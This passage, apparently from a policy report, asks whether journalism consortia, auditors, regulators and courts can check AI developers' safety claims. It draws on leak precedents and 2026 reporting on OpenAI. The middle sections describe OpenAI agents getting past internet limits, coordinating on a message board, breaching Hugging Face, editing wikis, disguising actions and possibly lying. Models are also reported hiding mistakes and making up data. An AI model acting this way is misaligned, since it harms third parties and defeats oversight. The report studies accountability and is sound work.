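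Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the exemption, saying it removed a "burdensome reporting requirement" for law-abiding business owners without compromising national security (Reuters, *Trump administration finalizes ownership reporting exemption for US firms*, 2026). The law has not been repealed. After the November 2026 midterm elections, leading lawmakers said they would push for a new crackdown on illicit money (Sallah and Salant, *New life for sweeping anti-corruption law with roots in Pittsburgh?*, 2026).

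Luxembourg opened its register of company owners to the public in 2019, which let reporters investigate owners without a leak. Reporters on the OpenLux project found that in 2020, for the first time, more companies deregistered in Luxembourg than registered there, according to Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026). In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that public access to such registers violated owners' privacy, and several countries closed theirs to the public.

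A disclosure law for AI developers could weaken in the same ways. Officials could exempt most companies, legislators could remove public access, or a court could rule that the law exposes too much. Reporters have good reason to save copies of system cards and safety frameworks while these documents are online.

### Testing what surveillance companies say

The offshore investigations were mostly about secret owners. Two projects on surveillance technology came closer to testing a technology company's public claims.

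In October 2025 Lighthouse Reports and its partners published an investigation of First Wap, a Jakarta company whose software, Altamides, could locate phones through weaknesses in the signalling system that connects mobile networks. They had an archive of about 1.5 million location records, covering more than 14,000 phone numbers. The people tracked included journalists, activists and business figures. Internal emails and other documents showed that First Wap's technology had served private clients as well as governments. This contradicted what companies that sell phone surveillance tools typically say, which is that governments use them against serious criminals and terrorists.

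An undercover reporter then posed as a buyer at a trade fair in Prague and asked about tracking environmental protesters. A First Wap sales executive discussed how the company might arrange such a deal despite sanctions. The company denied doing anything illegal and said there had been a misunderstanding about what was technically possible.

The First Wap investigation is probably the best precedent for checking an AI developer's claims about its conduct, because reporters could compare what the industry said about its customers with the company's own correspondence. They only had to establish who had used the software and against whom, not whether it was dangerous. The official results are much less impressive, as no court or regulator is known to have penalised First Wap over the findings. However, a year is a short time by the standards of the Panama Papers.

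The Pegasus Project had more effect on governments. NSO Group said it sold its spyware to vetted governments for fighting crime and terrorism, but the forensic tests had found traces of it on journalists' phones. In November 2021, less than four months after publication, the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, which sharply restricts what American companies can supply to listed firms. The department said governments had used NSO's tools to target journalists, activists and officials. Israel reportedly cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell such tools from 102 to 37. In 2023 President Biden barred American agencies from using commercial spyware that posed certain security or human rights risks.

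Other official responses were weaker. The European Parliament held a long inquiry and issued recommendations that governments did not have to follow. India's Supreme Court appointed a panel that examined 29 phones and found malware on five, but could not establish that it was Pegasus. The panel said the Indian government had not cooperated. NSO stayed in business, and by October 2025 a group of American investors had acquired it.

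NSO's troubles had other causes besides the Pegasus Project. Citizen Lab had been publishing research on Pegasus since 2016, and WhatsApp's 2019 lawsuit against NSO for hacking its users would have gone ahead without the consortium. A jury awarded WhatsApp about $167 million in May 2025. A judge later cut the award to about $4 million but ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp.

The American restrictions on NSO show that a government can act without proving a crime. The Commerce Department only had to decide that NSO's activities were contrary to American security or foreign policy interests. This power would be harder to use against OpenAI or Anthropic, because the Entity List is mainly for foreign companies. The government could instead stop buying from a domestic developer, though the government may depend on that developer's product.

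### Did a leak change policy in Xinjiang?

The China Cables, published in November 2019, included secret instructions for running the camps where China held Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. About two weeks later, Chinese officials announced that all the camps' "trainees" had "graduated". In 2026, Jan Švec, a political scientist in Prague, argued in the journal Modern China that international pressure had contributed to the change in policy.

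Švec credited both "the leaked documents and the imposition of sanctions" with greatly increasing public attention to Xinjiang in late 2019, according to an article by ICIJ. He also found that Chinese officials had reacted to the leaks as forcefully as to Western sanctions. State media attacked the reporting and insisted that it could have no influence.

Domino Theory, a publication that also discussed the study, gave another possible explanation, that the government closed camps because they had served their purpose and announced the "graduation" to declare victory. The timing fits both explanations. It also fits several other causes, since The New York Times had published a different leak about the camps a week before ICIJ, and the US House of Representatives had passed a bill on Xinjiang sanctions six days before the announcement. Minutes of Chinese leaders discussing why to close the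 camps would be stronger evidence than the order of events.

ICIJ's *2026 Q1 Impact Report* (2026) is fair in saying that the investigation "contributed" to a shift towards partly dismantling the camp system. The shift was only a limited success for the people detained, because many Uyghurs remained in ordinary prisons.

### Who counts the effects

Much of the evidence about consortia comes from the consortia themselves. They know their projects best and track the results, but they also need to impress donors. In its report on 2025, ICIJ told readers that its work stands out partly because of "what happens next".

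Consortia's lists of their impact can make loosely related events look like results. In 2026, ICIJ's Impact page listed the bankruptcy of a cryptocurrency machine operator and the conviction in Greece of Tal Dilian, the founder of the spyware company Intellexa. ICIJ had reported on both industries, but regulators had been pursuing the operator, and Greek journalists had done much to expose the wiretapping scandal. The page doesn't estimate how much ICIJ's work contributed.

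Failures are less well documented than successes. An official inquiry makes news when it opens but may close without an announcement, so a count of inquiries keeps growing even if most find nothing. People also write about the Panama Papers because they were so successful, and nobody seems to keep a list of consortium projects that had no effect. Averages based on the famous cases would therefore overstate the method's effectiveness.

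Some evidence is more trustworthy than this. ICIJ's review is more believable because ICIJ had little to gain from reporting that the reforms promised after the Pandora Papers had mostly faltered. O'Donovan's team and Švec did not work for ICIJ, although ICIJ gave O'Donovan's team access to data.

A consortium investigating AI could improve on this record with few extra resources. Before publication, the partners could list the outcomes they would count as successes, such as a corrected system card, a fine or a change in testing practice. An outside researcher could check for each outcome one, three and five years later and publish the failures along with the successes.

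### Which conditions an AI safety leak would share

The Panama Papers had unusual advantages. The files named people and companies, so tax offices could look up their returns. Most countries already had laws against hiding taxable income, and tax offices had the power to demand records and a financial reason to do so. An AI safety leak would have some of these advantages, depending on what it contained.

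| Condition | How it helped before | Whether an AI safety leak would have it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that name those responsible | Tax offices could open a separate case for each name | Partly: emails may name the managers who made a decision, but there would be few separate cases |
| An existing law | Governments could claim unpaid tax without passing a new law | Yes for some false statements and hidden incidents, but not for many risky decisions |
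| An agency able to act | Tax offices had investigators, legal powers and money to recover | Partly: California's Attorney General and the EU's AI Office have powers but little experience of such cases |
| Several countries able to act | One government's inaction did not stop the others | Partly: the EU can act against American developers that sell there, but most of the evidence is in the United States |
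| Evidence that officials can obtain themselves | Banks and company agents kept their own records | Often, if the developer has kept its logs, though it may hold the only copy |

California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a leading developer. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a leak that exposed a breach of European law could cost a company far more.

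A leak showing that a developer had published a false test result would be most likely to lead to official action, because investigators could compare the leaked log with the system card and apply an existing law. If a leak instead showed that executives had knowingly accepted a serious but legal risk, the outcome would be more like that of the Pandora Papers. The leak might embarrass the company and lead politicians to promise new rules, but reporters would have to keep checking for years whether those rules passed and were enforced.

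## What reporting has already established about AI developers

Newsrooms working alone have tested several AI developers' safety claims, usually with help from a few insiders. These newsrooms have been good at establishing how companies behaved and whether incidents happened, but much less good at establishing whether safety tests were sound.

### How the companies behaved

Reuters published the strongest evidence in August 2025, when its reporter Jeff Horwitz revealed the contents of Meta's 200-page rulebook for its chatbots. According to AIWI, the rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, and to give false medical information if they added a disclaimer. Meta's legal and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

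Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about the passages on children, Meta removed them and said they were mistakes that contradicted its policies. That explanation is hard to accept, given who had approved the rules. Meta also declined to release the revised version, so outsiders could not check what had replaced the passages. AIWI reports that 44 state attorneys general then wrote to AI companies, that the Senate and the Federal Trade Commission began inquiries, and that Meta overhauled its chatbot policies for teenagers. The document proved what Meta permitted, but reporters would have needed chat logs or their own tests to show how often the chatbots behaved that way.

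In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with eight people, that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. One of the eight had tested the model o3. Testers recalled having six months to test an earlier model, and said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. If so, a test lasting a few days could easily miss such capabilities.

OpenAI told the newspaper that automation had made its tests more efficient, and that the versions it tested were essentially the same as those it released. The second answer partly confirmed the story, because OpenAI no longer disputed that it had tested earlier versions, only that this mattered. METR also wrote that it had tested o3 for OpenAI in a relatively short time. AIWI counts this as corroboration, but METR could vouch only for how long its own testing took, not OpenAI's. Twenty months later, no one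 has published the schedules or test logs that would settle the question. AIWI credits the story with prompting scrutiny from Congress.

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. An investigation by The New Yorker in April 2026 found that the team got about 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary. The magazine had obtained memos by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic.

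Fortune had already reported in May 2024 that the team never received its promised share of computing power. OpenAI had given itself four years to deliver it, which makes an exact comparison difficult, but dissolved the team after less than one. Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

The documents also contained harsh judgements of Altman. One of Sutskever's memos listed Altman's alleged habits, starting with "Lying", and Amodei wrote that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". These judgements are weaker evidence than the computing figure because both men had fallen out with Altman, and Amodei now runs a competitor. An outside inquiry into the allegations behind Altman's brief removal in 2023 might have helped to assess them, but the investigators produced no written report.

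In the most recent of these stories, on 3 November 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI employees had warned executives and the board for years about weak security around the company's code, research and internal tools. Five people described the warnings, some of which dated from before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI*. They complained that OpenAI kept many projects in one shared code store, where staff could see technical details of work unrelated to their own. Three of them said that researchers' changes to internal testing tools did not always go through a security review.

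OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls. It also said the shared store does not contain model weights. The company accepted that the shared store existed but disputed how much danger it created. The insiders' account did not show that the weaknesses had caused a leak, or how many remained.

In July 2024 The New York Times revealed that a hacker had broken into an OpenAI messaging system the year before and taken details of its technology, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. According to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Does Not Disclose AI Technology Chatroom Hacking Incident*, executives told staff about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public, on the grounds that no customer or partner information was involved.

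### Who found the two big incidents of 2026

Hugging Face discovered the July breach of its systems without help from OpenAI or a newsroom. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had gone to the police but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

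OpenAI apparently did not know either. Fortune (2026), drawing on OpenAI's technical account of the breach, reported that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI found evidence implicating its own agents on 20 July and told the public a day later. An earlier Fortune (2026) article also concluded that OpenAI had been unaware of any attack on an outside company until Hugging Face announced it.

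But OpenAI had earlier warnings that its agents were misbehaving. Casar (2026), the congressman who later wrote to OpenAI about the dismissed researchers, listed them in a letter to Altman on 2 September. Agents first got past OpenAI's limits on internet access on 26 May. The company's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but it let the tests continue. About 1,200 agents coordinated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

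People outside the company also discovered the agents' activity on the German wiki. One of the site's moderators noticed the agents' pages in June and began deleting them. In late August Sydney Von Arx, the head of Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, an AI researcher, found the messages while searching the internet for AI agents acting without permission. They gave their report exclusively to Reuters, Seetharaman and Satter write in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

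About half of the agents' usernames suggested a link to OpenAI, but this was weak evidence because anyone can choose a username. The researchers also found that most of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and that OpenAI employees later visited the site repeatedly. OpenAI confirmed the link on 5 September.

Reuters added evidence that the researchers could not have found on the wiki. Four people told its reporters that some within OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation of such behaviour. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged a wider investigation and said it had disclosed relevant incidents.

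The table puts the two incidents on one timeline.

| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face breach | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May | | Agents make their first successful edit |
| 26 May | Agents first get past OpenAI's internet limits | |
| 21–22 June | | Someone on OpenAI's network visits the site; the editing stops the next day |
| 27 June and 5 July | OpenAI's security systems flag suspicious activity | |
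| 8–13 July | Agents carry out the main attack | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach | |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents did it | |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | |
| Late August | | Outside researchers find the messages |
| 4 September | | Reuters publishes |
| 5 September | | OpenAI confirms the incident |

### Weeks or months?

Accounts differ on how long OpenAI knew about the wiki before the public did. Reuters' sources said weeks. The researchers' evidence suggests OpenAI knew from 21 June, 75 days before the story appeared. On that date, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the site as a person would, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from this and other evidence that OpenAI knew before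 the Hugging Face breach and chose to keep quiet.

Both accounts could be true. An engineer might have found the wiki in June and cut off the agents' access without telling senior executives, who might have learned of it a month or more later. Someone at OpenAI looked at the site, and because the editing stopped the next day, that person very likely understood what was happening, but the visit doesn't show who else knew.

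OpenAI could have disclosed the episode before Reuters did. Casar and Representative Pat Ryan asked in August whether the company knew of other incidents like the Hugging Face breach. In a footnote to its reply on 31 August, OpenAI mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026", but it did not describe them or say how many there were. After the story appeared, OpenAI still did not say when it had learned of the wiki.

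Internal messages would probably settle the dispute, and so might the date when the European Commission received OpenAI's incident report about the wiki. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent the report but would not say when it arrived, Nolan reported. Under the EU code of practice, reporting deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of an incident. The date could still be inconclusive, because the episode did not fit neatly into any of the code's categories, as The Next Web explained, and OpenAI may have had no deadline to meet.

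OpenAI defended its silence by saying it had traditionally treated misalignment as a research question and described it in publications such as system cards. The Next Web argued in a separate article that OpenAI was publishing categories of risk while withholding particular instances. The criticism is fair, because a reader of a system card might learn that agents sometimes evade oversight without learning that agents had spent weeks doing so on a third party's website.

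### What came out after the wiki story

Within hours of the Reuters story, volunteers were finding more sites that the agents had used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Five days later, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that the count had reached at least 12.

Politicians responded the same week. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Altman for a list of every site the agents had used and the date OpenAI first knew, in a letter published by his office (2026). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach with 16 questions for Altman, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026). California's attorney general was also reportedly investigating the breach.

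OpenAI published its new reporting framework on 16 September, 12 days after the Reuters story. Constantin (2026) reported in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that the six incidents OpenAI disclosed that day included models hiding mistakes and making up data. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally.

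The New York Times reported on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian Medicare site. Days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). Altman responded to complaints about the delays by saying that "we have not been as fast as we would have liked", according to Koch and his colleagues.

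The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own records after the first reports. On 5 October it announced that agents it believed were OpenAI's had made unapproved edits to its wikis and had tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool. Their traffic may also have contributed to a partial outage in May. The foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026).

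### The benchmark version of Llama 4

Reporters have had much less success with test results. The best-known case, Meta's Llama 4, concerned ability rather than safety. When Meta released the model in April 2025, it advertised a high score on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The score belonged to an "experimental" version that Meta had tuned for conversation, which was different from the public version that developers could download.

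Outsiders noticed within days that the Meta model ranked second on LMArena was an experimental version, not the public one, partly because Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its own announcement. The public version ranked about 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and LMArena changed its own rules. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom versions, and it denied a more serious rumour that it had trained the model on test questions.

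Anonymous Meta engineers also described the substitution, according to AIWI. Yann LeCun, who had recently left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, went further in January 2026. He told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

AIWI combines the benchmark story in one entry with reports that a larger Llama 4 model, Behemoth, was not ready. It lists a fall in Meta's share price, a new head of AI and about 600 layoffs among the consequences. Attributing all of this to the benchmark story would probably overstate its effect, because Meta had several other reasons to reorganise its AI division.

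This case was unusually easy to check. Meta had released the public model, and LMArena could put it through the same contest as the tuned one. Outsiders rarely have either advantage with a safety test, which the developer runs privately.

### Compiling what is already public

In June 2025, two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published the OpenAI Files, a collection of legal complaints, open letters, social media posts and press reports about OpenAI's leadership, governance and safety culture. In *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, Nolan (2025) reported that much of the material had already appeared in the press. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

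A compilation like The OpenAI Files puts no new source at risk, and readers can check its references. It can also reveal a pattern that no single article shows, such as several senior people leaving with similar complaints. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's superalignment team, wrote when he left in 2024 that safety had taken "a back seat to shiny products". The OpenAI Files puts remarks like his alongside accounts of other departures.

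The groups that compiled the Files wanted OpenAI to change its governance and chose material that documented concerns, so the length of the collection doesn't measure OpenAI's overall conduct. Several of the articles may also repeat one person's account. The Files are therefore most useful as an index for reporters, who can check each original source and ask OpenAI about it.

### Which claims reporters have tested

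Reporters have been best at testing yes-or-no claims about conduct and events, such as whether Meta's rules permitted something or whether OpenAI's agents used the wiki. They needed a document or a public trace, which the company could then confirm in a sentence. They have found it harder to show why a company acted or who knew. OpenAI, for example, confirmed the wiki episode but denied the account of its lawyers' role.

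Journalists have hardly tested developers' claims about safety measurements. None of the stories above showed that a developer had published a false score on a safety test, and neither did any of the 16 cases on AIWI's list. Developers may report their scores honestly, or the people who could expose a false score may be too few and too easy to identify. There is not enough public evidence to tell which explanation is right.

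Reporting has done little better at checking argument claims. The Reuters security story came closest, because some of its sources believed that managers had put speed ahead of protection. But that was an opinion about priorities, and OpenAI could respond with a different one.

### How often anonymous accounts held up

Five of the stories relied at least partly on anonymous insiders: those on OpenAI's testing, Meta's chatbot rules, Llama 4, the German wiki and OpenAI's security. In three of them, the company or a named insider later confirmed the central fact. OpenAI conceded part of each of the other two stories but disputed what that part meant. No public evidence has shown any of the five to be false.

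An anonymous OpenAI employee's remark to TIME also proved accurate. The employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which Blumenthal quoted in his letter. Within three weeks of the letter, OpenAI had disclosed the six new incidents and the contact with government websites.

These five stories are too few to give a reliable rate, and they are among the best known. Editors had probably turned down weaker tips, and a false story about an obscure subject might never attract a correction. Companies also tended to confirm what a reporter could prove with a document or a web page, and to deny or ignore claims about private conversations. An insider whose documented claims were confirmed could still be wrong about the others.

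### The case that competing newsrooms are enough

These stories are a good argument against forming a consortium at all. The researchers found the wiki messages in late August, and by 16 September Reuters had published, OpenAI had confirmed the episode and introduced a new disclosure policy, and other newsrooms had reported more sites. If a consortium had kept the wiki secret for the ten months that ICIJ's cryptocurrency investigation took, the operators of other affected sites would not have known to check their records.

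Most of the evidence was also small enough in volume for one newsroom to handle, so fewer people could reveal a source's identity. Vox, working alone, got OpenAI to abandon its exit agreements in about a week.

Competition can also improve accuracy. If Fortune reports independently that the superalignment team never got its computing power, and The New Yorker finds the same thing two years later, their findings are better evidence than those of two partners sharing one set of notes. Rivals have a reason to look for mistakes in each other's scoops. The New Yorker even had a commercial reason to hold back, since its owner, Condé Nast, signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in 2024.

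But this record has large gaps. Most of AIWI's 16 cases concern OpenAI or xAI, and none concerns Google DeepMind. That could mean Google DeepMind has fewer problems, or only that its employees talk less. Competing reporters tend to go where insiders are already talking, and no editor is responsible for covering the companies the others miss.

Newsrooms were also sometimes slower than they looked. Reuters published soon after the researchers found the wiki, but more than two months after someone from OpenAI had visited it. In that time, no reporter noticed thousands of messages on a public website. Newsrooms also often move on after a scoop, which may be why the public still cannot tell how long OpenAI tests its models.

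### Which stories a consortium would have improved

The wiki story would have gained the most from a consortium, because the affected sites were in several countries and their operators held records that the first researchers could not see. Partners in Germany, Australia and the United States could have asked local operators and officials to search for the same patterns of activity. The public might then have received one account of the agents' behaviour instead of learning about it in instalments over a month.

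A consortium might also have produced more consistent figures. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits by the agents. SiliconANGLE reported roughly 17,000 posts on the German site and 18,000 across all the sites in the report, while The Next Web attributed all 18,000 to the German site. Blumenthal wrote of nearly 20,000. Accounts of the episode's length also differed. SiliconANGLE reported about four weeks between the first successful edit and the last, Fortune reported roughly two months, and an Ars Technica article, *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, reported six weeks. The Ars Technica article also noted that the researchers acknowledged gaps in their understanding of what the agents had done. These differences don't change the main finding, but a company could use them to cast doubt on the rest of the reporting.

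OpenAI had a legitimate complaint about its right of reply. It asked to see the researchers' report before publication, and Reuters and the researchers refused. Its spokesperson said the company could not respond meaningfully to findings it had not reviewed, although by the day before it had analysed enough of the material to dispute that the agents had tried to hack the site. Reporters often have good reason not to share a full report. A consortium could instead have put each finding to OpenAI in writing, including the visit on 21 June, and asked when executives learned of it.

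Reuters could have avoided the usual delay by publishing the first discovery at once and then sharing the wider search with partners. Something like this happened anyway, because the researchers posted the agents' messages online and volunteers joined in. But they had no agreed way to check one another's findings and no access to private server records.

The Financial Times story on shortened testing covered only OpenAI, so readers could not tell whether the company was unusual. A consortium could have asked every developer how many days it spent testing each model, which version it tested, and how long outside evaluators had. Partners in Britain and the United States could then have compared the answers with what evaluators and former staff remembered. Even a refusal to answer would have been informative if other companies had replied.

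Sharing The New Yorker's documents with more readers might also have helped. Other newsrooms could have compared Sutskever's and Amodei's accounts with their own interviews, and a technical partner could have worked out what the 1 to 2 per cent figure was a percentage of. A consortium would have added little to the Meta story, because the company confirmed the document, or to the Llama 4 story, because anyone could download the public model.

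A consortium might have made the security story riskier. Five people had described weaknesses in how OpenAI protected its code, and some of those weaknesses may still have existed. Sharing the details with dozens of newsrooms would have given hackers more places to steal them from, and the extra reporters would have had little to check without documents.

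## How consortia compare with auditors, regulators and courts

A consortium would add to several other outside checks on AI developers. Third-party evaluators test models or study incidents with the company's permission. Auditors, who have barely started work on AI, would compare a company's safety claims and practices with a standard. Regulators can demand files and punish violations, and courts can order each side in a lawsuit to hand over evidence.

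| | Evaluators | Auditors | Regulators | Courts | Consortia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | What the developer agrees to share | Internal records, staff and models, if the proposals succeed | Whatever the law lets them demand | Files relevant to the case | What sources bring, plus public evidence |
| **Company's consent** | Needed | Needed, unless a law requires the audit | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
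| **Technical skill** | High | High, but few firms have it | Varies widely | Low, so judges rely on expert witnesses | Low, so reporters rely on partners |
| **Power to compel** | None | None of their own | Subpoenas and often fines | Orders, with penalties for disobeying | None |
| **Independence** | Limited by the need to keep access | Limited if the company pays | Usually strong, but open to political pressure | Strong | Strong, except where partners have deals or lawsuits |
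| **Speed** | Days to months | Unknown for AI | Months to years | Often years | Usually months to a year or more |
| **Publicity** | A report the developer may redact | Probably a summary | Often secret until a case or settlement | Open hearings, but some sealed files | As much as the newsrooms choose |

Evaluators and auditors can see the most technical detail, but the company can usually limit what they examine. Regulators and courts don't need the company's consent, though it can contest their demands for months. A consortium needs neither consent nor legal powers, but its reporters see only what sources can get out of the company.

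These checks sometimes work only in combination. EY audited the German payments company Wirecard for about a decade and approved its accounts. In 2019 the Financial Times began publishing stories based on leaked internal documents, and Germany's financial regulator responded by filing a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's reporters. Another story that October led Wirecard to hire KPMG for a special audit. KPMG could not verify most of the profits in question, and in June 2020 EY refused to approve the latest accounts because €1.9 billion was missing. Wirecard collapsed within days. The reporters had identified what needed checking, but auditors had to ask banks for confirmation to establish that the money was missing.

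### What AI auditors would see

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to verify AI developers' claims using confidential information. The auditors would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security and wider social harms, such as addiction to AI. They would also examine the whole company, not only its released products, because a model can cause harm while still in testing, as in the Hugging Face breach.

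Auditors might see the inside of a model, how the company trained it, governance records and how the company divides its computing power. They could also interview staff. Records of computing power would show, for example, whether OpenAI's superalignment team received the share the company had promised. A few auditors could read the most sensitive files on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, but the public might get only a summary or a redacted version.

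An audit can range from reading the company's own report to searching for forged evidence, so the proposal sets four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential information, trust the company's statements less and assess the organisation as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the third and fourth levels, which are not yet feasible, auditors would take still less for granted, and at the fourth they could rule out significant deception by the company.

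To check a company's claim that "we tested before release", an auditor at the first level might read the test report the company supplied. At the second level, the auditor could also question the testers and compare their answers with internal records. If managers had forged the logs and told the testers what to say, even a second-level audit might miss the deception, but one employee with the original log could expose it.

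Audits are also weaker when the company chooses and pays the auditor, because it can replace a strict one. The proposal would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It would also create a body to supervise auditors, similar to the one the United States created for company auditors after the Enron scandal. Even a good audit can go out of date within days or weeks if the company changes the model.

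### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI have promised to hire auditors. In September 2026 they signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a four-point plan that relies on self-regulation, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord set no dates, but the White House published some in early December, which Stan (2026) listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

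The promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December date just by signing a contract with an auditor. The value of the audits will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see, who can dismiss them and how much they publish. Reporters could ask all six companies for those terms in January and print the answers side by side.

### Six days at OpenAI

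The investigation by METR and Redwood Research after the Hugging Face breach is the best recent example of what outsiders can learn with a developer's consent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of access in unusual detail. The three researchers spent two days at OpenAI in late July. After they reported that their data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in all.

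On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received a broader set, which brought the total to roughly 1,300. To see how much was still missing, they took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity in that period. Reporters with a leak could run the same check if they had two sets of records that should match.

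The researchers had transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and they questioned nine OpenAI staff in some depth. No newsroom has had comparable access to an AI incident. The researchers found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions the agents had successfully disguised, so even a genuine log from the breach could be false in places.

But OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It chose the dates, and the agreement covered seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The researchers could not assess the company's safeguards, its own inquiry or whether the breach was part of a wider pattern. They also could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the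 private version. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted.

METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, over a fifth of what ICIJ spent on data and technology in 2025. The researchers needed the credits because many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). If each transcript held, say, 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 65 years to read all 1,300 transcripts.

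The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes, and the researchers could not rule out that some had lied. A consortium with the same files would face the same difficulty, and could not safely use OpenAI's models to solve it.

OpenAI also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims. METR's involvement is therefore not an endorsement of everything OpenAI published about the breach.

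### What governments can demand

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not need OpenAI's permission to investigate the same breach. He served the company with an investigative subpoena at the end of September 2026 (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued it on 16 November.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of every incident it knew about. If the allegations are accurate, three invited researchers received far more raw evidence in a month than the state had obtained through its subpoenas by mid-November. But the researchers had agreed to narrow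 questions, whereas the state wanted to know about all the incidents and might punish the company for them.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Outsiders had not known this; volunteers searching the web had found about a dozen affected sites. The two figures count different things, but the gap suggests how much an outside search can miss.

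The complaint also challenges particular safety claims, alleging that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state brought the case under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so its power to act on misleading statements does not depend only on SB 53. These are still one side's allegations. OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*), but that does not settle whether its earlier statements were true.

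The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is conducting a separate inquiry. Curi reported in mid-October that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). On 26 October, the agency demanded that Anthropic executives testify (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). It has not announced any findings.

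The FTC also planned to request information from METR, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which cited CBS News. The request would help investigators, since METR has seen files that OpenAI kept from the public. It could also make developers more careful about what they show evaluators.

### Files that come out in court

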